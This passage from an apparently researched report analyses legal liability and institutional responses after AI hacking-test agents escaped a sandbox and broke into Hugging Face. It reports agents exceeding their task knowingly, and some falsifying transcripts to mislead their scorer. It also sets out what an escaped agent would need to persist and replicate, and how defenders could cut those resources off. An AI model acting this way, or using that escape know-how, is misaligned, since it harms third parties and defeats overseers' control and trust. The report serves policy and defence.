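| CFAA: sending code that causes damage | Knowingly sent the code and intended the damage | The agent chose the code and sent it |
| CFAA: recklessly causing damage | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage | Carelessness about damage does not supply an intention to enter |
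| Computer Misuse Act, section 1: unauthorised access | Intended to reach a program or data and knew that the access was unauthorised | Staff did not know about the access |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3: impairing a computer | Knew that the act was unauthorised, and intended the impairment or was reckless about it | Staff did not know about the act |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that a prosecutor might be able to use the CFAA's recklessness offence, by arguing that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it told a highly capable model to exploit software, switched off its safeguards and left it a restricted path to the internet. But the offence, as they quote it, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. A company can be very careless about containing an agent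 without intending to access anyone's computer.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. Schneier asks how the Hugging Face attack is different, since the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. One difference is that Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI tried, badly, to contain its agents and did not mean them to reach Hugging Face. Morris misjudged how much damage his program would do, but the court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended any. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, which differs from the Hugging Face attack in the same way, because Porsche deliberately sent a software update to customers' vehicles but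 did not expect it to damage them.

That defence weakens with each similar incident. American courts can treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. When OpenAI restarted its test on July 7, its staff knew that agents had taken over a server, but it was OpenAI's own. The published record does not show that whoever approved the restart expected a break-in elsewhere and chose not to look. A developer that ran the same test in the same way now would find it harder to plead ignorance.

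British law has a similar gap. Under section 3, "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, so an agent's action could count as its operator's. But HSF Kramer sees no obvious way to convict a person who did not know that the agent would act against an outside computer. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm online.

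### When access is unauthorised

Besides intent, the law requires that the access be unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used a database that he was allowed to search, but for an improper purpose. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court held that people with permission to use a computer exceed that permission when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason. The court compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down.

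The gate was down for the agents that entered Hugging Face's live systems, and finding a key to it did not give them the owner's permission. The UN's statistics service was open to everyone, and in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found that collecting public data is not access "without authorization". So 16,000 unwelcome requests for public figures would probably not be a crime under the CFAA. The Medicare portal is a harder case. The agent could reach the files only by getting round restrictions, and a court would have to decide whether those restrictions closed the gate or left it open but badly marked.

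### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on agents and authorisation is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can buy things for its user. Amazon objected that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself. After trying technical blocks and a formal warning, Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, temporarily barring Perplexity from letting the assistant into Amazon's store.

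The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. Its decision depended on how the assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes.

1. The user asks for a product, and the browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next on the page.
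4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. It also reasoned that the assistant itself could not be the intruder: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make ordinary users criminals. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, courts resolve doubts about its meaning against liability.

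The judges limited the ruling to these facts. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a website. They also did not decide whether Perplexity had permission or whether it might be liable under other kinds of law.

OpenAI would gain little from this decision in a case about Hugging Face, because it ran the agents on its own machines and no customer had asked them for anything. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for the person using it. A prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access.

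The decision may also lead companies to make their agents harder to trace without making them any safer. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit, but a developer's gateway is one of the easiest places to sign an agent's requests so that they can be traced.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling made it harder for website owners to protect themselves against "rogue actions" by powerful agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

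Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. At a hearing on November 20, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is still undecided and at an early stage.

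### Website terms

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon now relies more on contract law. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

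Contract law suits this kind of dispute because Amazon doesn't have to prove that anyone is a hacker, but it must find someone who agreed to the contract, and that may be the customer rather than the developer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article, worries that sites could use such terms to restrict access so widely that people risk a lawsuit by visiting pages without checking the rules. He also accepts that operators need some legal backing to keep out hostile visitors.

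Terms of service are much less useful against an agent that isn't shopping for anyone. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and may have accepted terms that forbid break-ins, but the agents used strangers' accounts. The owner of a small public wiki may have no terms at all. Companies that deploy agents can at least settle in advance who pays if an agent exceeds its authority, and HSF Kramer advises them to check whether their contracts and insurance cover damage to outsiders.

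### A negligence claim over Hugging Face

Negligence does not require intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that it may fit the Hugging Face case better than computer-crime law, because OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards in an environment that could not contain its agents, and an uninvolved company suffered the harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the fault.

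If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. People who do something dangerous generally owe care to anyone they could foreseeably hurt, and testing hacking agents on machines with a route to the internet seems to qualify. But American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss when the two sides had no relevant contract and nobody suffered injury or property damage. Hugging Face would probably argue that taking over and corrupting its servers damaged its property, but a court might not agree.

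Breach, the failure to take reasonable care, looks easier to prove. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a warning in the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI researchers helped to write. The paper, published on May 11, found that agents looked for weaknesses other than the one assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them did not count because it had used another weakness. That made it foreseeable that agents would ignore the limits of a task, though not necessarily that they would attack another company. The later warnings were closer to what happened, because by the time OpenAI restarted the test, its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over the package store.

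OpenAI could reply that it had repaired the store before the restart. A court would judge the repairs by what OpenAI knew on July 7, not by what followed. But three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store had failed the day before. It is hard to see why a careful company would have gone ahead without someone watching the run closely.

On causation, Hugging Face would argue that the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the test closed. OpenAI could point to the flaws in Hugging Face's own dataset service, the broad credentials on its workers and the keys that users had left in public. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it would not block these arguments about human fault. California divides damages according to fault, so OpenAI's arguments would be more likely to reduce an award than to defeat the claim.

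The remaining element is loss. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion with outside specialists, rebuild machines and replace credentials, all of which costs money. As far as anyone knows, its customers lost little. Hugging Face might prefer to settle privately, because OpenAI is a customer and has worked with it on the investigation.

Hugging Face could add a civil claim under the CFAA. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what such a claim requires, including a loss of at least $5,000. Hugging Face could easily show that loss, since the statute counts the cost of responding to an intrusion. But it would have trouble proving intentional access, as a prosecutor would, and the statute bars civil claims for negligently designed software.

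For smaller victims, suing costs too much relative to the loss. The German wiki's operator spent some hours cleaning up, and no lawyer would sue OpenAI over that. Dozens of such losses may add up to serious harm without making a lawsuit worthwhile for any one victim, so a public authority may have to bring the case.

### Who has to report an intrusion

A victim's duty to report an attack does not depend on who or what carried it out. Under European and British data protection law, a company must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, even an accidental one. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers important services, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. HSF Kramer concludes that these duties and deadlines are the same when an agent is involved.

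Developers have separate and much narrower duties. The table compares three laws that require them to report incidents involving their most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What | "Serious incidents", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving injury, death or catastrophic harm | Largely the same incidents as in California |
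| To whom | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Would it cover the July intrusion? | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not, and it takes effect only in January 2027 |

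California's definition has four parts. The first covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A third covers loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. On the published facts, the Hugging Face intrusion meets none of these three.

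The last part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out that deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. OpenAI could argue more convincingly that its agents broke through its controls without deceiving it, and that a break-in with no injuries does not show a catastrophic risk. Even if the law did require OpenAI to report the incident, the report would go to the state, and OpenAI would not have to announce it publicly.

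SB 53 applies to models a company has trained, whether or not it sells them, so it makes no difference that OpenAI never meant to release the main model. How the EU's AI Act applies is less clear, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, some of the agents inside Hugging Face were using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The European definition also makes the answer hard to predict. An intrusion might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so the deadline would have been July 25. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2.

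State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished. Governor Newsom had vetoed his earlier bill, and industry pressure softened this one. Under the law's narrow definition, California requires developers to report an incident only if the consequences are extreme. Yet the developer may be the only one able to report when the victim has noticed nothing, as happened with Anthropic's intrusions.

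### What governments have done so far

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, the most forceful public step so far. A state can sue over many small incidents together, which individual victims can't easily do.

Reuters reported on September 30 that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain a binding order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

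Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September. Legislative inquiries, including the hearing in Australia's parliament, can obtain testimony and embarrass a company, but they do not decide whether it broke the law or make it compensate anyone.

On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it morally binding. It could still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers, and the FTC can act against companies for deception.

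The government can also use export controls, a much blunter instrument, as it did against Anthropic in June. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, calls export controls a de facto kill switch with serious due process problems. A government can use them to stop a developer within days, but they don't set a clear rule for developers to follow in advance or compensate victims.

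### Does existing law leave a gap?

The case for relying on existing law is strongest for compensation. Negligence law has adapted to many new machines, and AB 316 deals with the most obvious excuse. HSF Kramer expects civil claims to raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal ones, though it is uncertain whether courts will hold a company responsible for an agent as they would for an employee's wrongdoing at work. A criminal rule that ignored intent could punish the wrong people, such as the man with the gym booking.

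People who see a gap in the law can point to a comparison made by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. He told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, people would call it espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. The comparison is fair about the damage, but the law has good reasons to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents. Csernatoni and Pawlak make a more useful criticism of European rules. They think there are enough of them, but that they were built for human operators and static software. An approval given before release does little to control an agent that changes its plan halfway through a task.

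The gap in criminal law is fairly narrow. It concerns developers and operators who take an obvious risk with other people's systems but intend no harm. A new offence of reckless release could cover them, as Mishcon de Reya suggests, but legislators would have to word it so that it did not deter volunteers from publishing security tools. The gap in reporting requirements is wider and easier to close. A law could require developers to report whenever their agents enter a third party's system without authorisation, even if nobody was harmed and the model was not for sale.

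### Whether penalties deter anyone

The threat of punishment cannot deter an agent the way it deters a person. Some of the agents in the July attack recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. Any deterrence has to work on the companies behind the agents, and there is little direct evidence of how well it works.

The size of the penalties gives some indication of how strongly the law constrains developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about two days of that spending. European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is large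 enough to concern its board.

Publicity seems to have had a faster effect than law. Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's admission, without a court order. But publicity has limits too. In the week after the admission, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

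Liability could even discourage openness. OpenAI's detailed report of what its staff saw in May and June also gives anyone suing it a list of evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to investigate or publish less. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a documented assessment can help defend against a claim of recklessness. That advice would make companies more careful if they wrote the assessment before the test and took it seriously, but would achieve much less if they treated it as paperwork.

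### Why defenders may not strike back

A defender who traces an attack to a particular machine may want to break into it, delete the stolen files and shut down the agent. In the United States, that would usually be a crime under the CFAA. The statute exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work, but not a private victim acting in self-defence. The defender would also meet the intent requirement much more clearly than OpenAI did, because it would enter the other machine deliberately. A British company that knowingly entered an attacker's computer would have the same problem under the Computer Misuse Act.

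Congress has considered loosening this rule. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have allowed some victims to enter an attacker's network, but it never passed. A 2015 federal law on sharing information about cyber threats authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that break into or substantially harm someone else's systems.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the restriction makes sense. If Hugging Face had attacked the outside systems the agents were using, it would have hurt two more victims and perhaps destroyed evidence that later led to OpenAI. An attacker could also arrange for one innocent company to strike another. Mistakes would spread quickly if both sides used agents.

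Defenders are still free to block an intruder on their own systems and record its activity. Beyond those systems, they can ask a hosting company to act, or they can go to the police, who may obtain a warrant for actions the victim cannot legally take.

Some defences fall in between. A defender could leave text on a decoy server that tells an intruding agent to stop, which seems no riskier legally than posting a warning sign. Text that tricks the agent into deleting files on its operator's computer is closer to sending harmful code, and the defender might not be excused just because the agent came looking for it. Companies that use agents for defence have to word their instructions carefully for the same reason. An agent told to stop an attack by any available means might follow the intruder back into a third party's network, and the company would then have to explain what it had intended.

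## What can institutions do together against an agent that no single operator can stop?

An attacked company can shut an agent out of its own systems, but it cannot switch off the machines the agent runs on. If an agent ran in several places with nobody in charge of it, removing it would require joint action by police, courts and the companies that rent out computers, host AI models, move money and connect networks. Such groups have dismantled large networks of hijacked computers after years of preparation. No agent is known to have survived without a controller. Most arrangements that would help against one that did are voluntary, and nobody has authority over all the companies that would have to act.

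### What an agent without a controller would need

To keep running, the agent would need a copy of its model's parameters, computers powerful enough to run them, and money or a stolen account to pay for the computers. To survive removal, it would also need copies in more than one place and a way to replace the ones it lost.

An agent could download the parameters of an open-weight model but would have to steal those of a closed one. Either way, the files are large. A big open-weight model takes up several hundred gigabytes, while WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, took up less than four megabytes. An ordinary office computer cannot run a model that large, and the owner of a machine that can may notice the transfer or the heavy use of its AI chips.

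In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, Future of Life Institute head Anthony Aguirre describes how an agent could escape its developer's control. An agent trying to bend the rules might contact a cloud company and arrange to run on rented hardware. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for the hardware might not know the agent was there.

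Paying for servers would be less of a problem for the agent than it may seem. If a server that can run one large model rents for $20 an hour, twenty would cost $9,600 a day. Banks open accounts only for people and registered organisations, so the agent would need someone else's account, a human helper or cryptocurrency. But in the worst theft of AI access that Mandiant handled in 2026, the charges reached $1 million before the victim stopped them, enough to rent the twenty servers for more than three months.

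### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate of the leading models rose from under 5% to over 60%. Agents tested in early 2025 could start machines through a cloud company's controls but failed its identity checks.

These were simplified steps in controlled settings. The Institute considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed, because the agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an attempt needed five steps and each had an independent 60% chance of success, about 8% of attempts would succeed. An agent that could retry a failed step would succeed much more often, unless the failure led someone to close its account.

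Developers have released stronger models since those tests, so the 60% figure is probably out of date. The Hugging Face attack provides newer evidence of a different kind. OpenAI's agents gained a lot of access and ran commands on outside machines, but they still depended on models that stayed at OpenAI, so they stopped when their runs ended.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that fears of a takeover would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. The Institute's results partly address this, since they cover the steps of replication but not the whole process. He also objected that today's best models need massive data centres to run. A service with millions of users does need them, but a single copy of a model needs far less. One server with eight high-end AI chips can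 hold many of the large open-weight models, and Hugging Face ran one on its own machines in July. His objection is stronger for a swarm of a thousand agents, which would need computing power that relatively few companies can supply.

### Who could cut off each need

Having few suppliers helps defenders because they know whom to contact. The table lists each thing an agent would need, with the institutions that could withhold it.

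| Need | Who could cut it off | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and other owners of AI chips | Check new customers, suspend accounts, switch off machines | Private hardware, and small suppliers that check little |
| A hosted model | The company that hosts it | Revoke keys and close accounts | Does not affect open-weight models running elsewhere |
| Money | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Freeze accounts and refuse transfers | No company can freeze some cryptocurrency wallets |
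| Names for its servers | Domain registrars, which sell website names | Suspend the names | The agent can use numerical addresses instead |
| Contact between copies | Network operators | Block known machines and warn their owners | Messages can pass through ordinary websites |

Some of these institutions already have a duty to act. Since April 2024, registrars' contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, have required them to respond to solid evidence that a botnet is using a domain name. Cloud companies can usually suspend a customer under their own terms. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

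Identity checks work best against an agent trying to open a new account. They would not have stopped the agents of July 2026, which used real people's accounts. To catch an agent in a stolen account, the cloud company has to notice a change in use, such as a small design firm suddenly renting dozens of AI servers at night. A spending limit set in advance by the customer would also stop the agent, even if nobody noticed the change.

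Timing matters as much as access. Suppose an agent has 20 copies on separate servers, and each copy can set up another in two days. They would add about ten copies a day, so companies removing one a day would fall further behind. If the companies tried to remove all 20 at once, and each removal had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of getting them all would still be only 36%. At the same rate of copying, one surviving copy would become 20 in about nine days.

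Institutions could improve their chances of stopping the agent by finding something that all its copies depend on. If the copies all paid from one account, freezing it would affect every copy, including those nobody had found. A shared stolen key or message board would give defenders a similar opportunity. To find such a dependency, investigators might want to watch the agent before removing anything, but this would give it more time to spread.

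### The Emotet takedown

Police dealt with a similar problem when they dismantled Emotet, a botnet whose operators let other criminals use it to deliver malicious software. The US Department of Justice estimated that Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

German police had been investigating the malicious software Emotet since August 2018. In late January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers around the world. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the work. Police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a replacement file. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and, on April 25, deleted Emotet, but it didn't remove any other malicious software that Emotet had installed.

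Emotet came back in November 2021, when another botnet began installing a new version of it. The takedown had taken almost two and a half years to prepare and kept Emotet away for about ten months. It still prevented a great deal of crime in that time, so a takedown can be worthwhile even if it isn't permanent.

An autonomous agent could be easier to remove than Emotet in one respect, because it would need AI chips that most of Emotet's victims did not have. In other respects it might be harder, because Emotet's programs waited for their operators' instructions, while an agent could change its plan as soon as the first servers disappeared. Police would also have no one to arrest who knew where the remaining copies were.

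Two and a half years would be far too long against an agent that spreads in days. But much of the slow work can happen beforehand. Companies can agree on emergency contacts and on the evidence they require before suspending a customer. Prosecutors can prepare applications for court orders like the one that let the FBI clean private email servers in 2021. Both can also run exercises to find out, for example, whether a cloud company's night staff are allowed to disconnect a large customer.

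### Electromagnetic pulses, internet shutdowns and hunting AI

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider measures that would affect everyone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for the research organisation RAND. He assumed that an AI had already spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing in 2026 came close to that. He considered only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

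The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres, the most likely targets, may weaken it more than most. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

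The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and to separate its copies, but the internet has no central switch. One possible target is the set of root servers that help computers translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most names would keep working for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and a capable AI could do without names.

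The largest network companies could cause a much wider outage if they all stopped directing traffic, but many of them are based abroad, outside the American government's control. Physical disconnection would be slower still. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some traffic.

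Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies would keep running on machines that still had electricity, and people would have to find and delete them without the internet while the outage disrupted hospitals, payment systems and power companies.

The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the AI needs. He also considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue system and delete it. A hunting AI could have whole data centres to run on, while its target would have to find machines wherever it could. He rates these tools as relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. To succeed, a hunting AI might need so much independence that its makers would lose control of it as well.

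The incidents of 2026 strengthen that last doubt, because models from both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their instructions during hacking tests. A hunting AI would have orders to break into other people's computers and spread, so it would be much harder to tell when it had exceeded its task.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they lack worldwide reach, though he thinks they are probably essential to a full strategy. Local measures make much more sense than the global tools against any agent that seems plausible in the near future, because a cloud company that disconnects one server harms very few people and can reconnect it the next day.

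### Could a swarm take over the internet by 2027?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like July's could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

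Amodei was describing what a more capable swarm might be able to do if it were as badly aligned as the one in July, not predicting that it would happen. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that the essay called for the industry to slow down and proposed three steps towards doing so. Anthropic committed to the first step, independent evaluators, regardless of what other companies did.

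Many security specialists rejected Amodei's forecast that AI agents could hack the internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive, even for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The internet consists of many separate networks that use different technology, so a flaw in one may not exist in the next. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not explained how a swarm of agents would do it in practice.

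An ordinary botnet uses hijacked devices and costs little to run, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. The company behind a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Stolen accounts loosen these limits, but a larger swarm would run up larger bills, which the victims would be more likely to notice.

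Others thought that a swarm could do enormous harm without controlling the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. A single company's software has caused widespread damage before. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting product and caused damage that American officials estimated at about $10 billion. AI can already help build this kind of weapon. Researchers at Calif used AI models to help make a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the owners' contacts without anyone clicking a link.

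Some critics also dispute what July showed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that it was a case of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the sandboxes had extremely lax security and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Both are largely right about how the agents got out, but that offers limited reassurance about 2027 because another company will probably be negligent with a better model.

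Little evidence supports the claim about the entire internet. In July, about 700 agents took several days to get deep into one company, whose staff then shut them out. To hold the whole internet, a swarm would have to keep control of millions of different systems while their owners repaired them. The damage estimate is less outlandish, since a flaw in one popular product can reach a large share of the world's computers, but hundreds of billions of dollars would still be at least twenty times the estimate for NotPetya. Institutions would do better to prepare for a fast attack through a few common products, which could happen whether or not Amodei is right.

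### Arrangements that exist in December 2026

Several arrangements could help with such an attack, but they are at very different stages.

| Arrangement | In place | Promised or proposed | Who can order action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing attack indicators | Published threat reports, notices to victims, direct contact between companies | A common channel that also serves small victims | Each company, on its own systems |
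| Independent investigation | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | The same after every serious incident | The developer, which chooses whom to admit |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic, and a first phase with four organisations at OpenAI | Employee-like access at OpenAI, more evaluators at Anthropic | The developer |
| Support for open-source maintainers | Some paid security staff, free tools and grants | Steady funding that matches how widely people use the software | Maintainers and registries, for their own projects |
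| US-China incident channel | An announcement in September | Quick and reliable use in an emergency | Each government, in its own territory |

#### Sharing attack indicators

An attack indicator is evidence, such as a network address or the fingerprint of a file, that helps others recognise the same intruder. In July, Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. If Hugging Face had been able to send that address to every large developer at once, OpenAI might have recognised it within hours.

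Developers share some information. Google and Anthropic publish reports on attackers, and OpenAI notifies organisations that its agents may have affected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The owner of a small wiki isn't a member and would have to work out which developer to contact.

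Sharing information about attackers between developers and cloud companies may matter more as open-weight models improve. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that attackers blocked by Claude's safeguards had in some cases switched to open-source models. Anthropic can't see what they do after they switch, but a cloud company that knew their addresses and methods might recognise them when they rented machines.

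Indicators go out of date quickly, since an agent can change its network address in moments. They may contain customers' data or working passwords, and a company facing lawsuits may hesitate to share anything that could become evidence. Because legal reporting duties are narrow, companies mostly decide for themselves what to share.

#### Independent investigation

The outside investigation of the July attack shows how much such work depends on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days, then asked them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The company could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from agents' reasoning. The investigation did not cover how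 OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might make other companies less willing to invite outsiders. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not face this pressure. An airline, for example, cannot stop official accident investigators from examining its aircraft.

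Investigators also need evidence that agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to mislead the test's scorer. Developers should therefore keep a separate record that the agents cannot reach. Without one, outsiders with full access could still be studying a false account.

#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company before anything has gone wrong. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged matters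 and details of model architecture.

The right to publish is the biggest improvement on the terms at OpenAI in July. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove information only if it falls into narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

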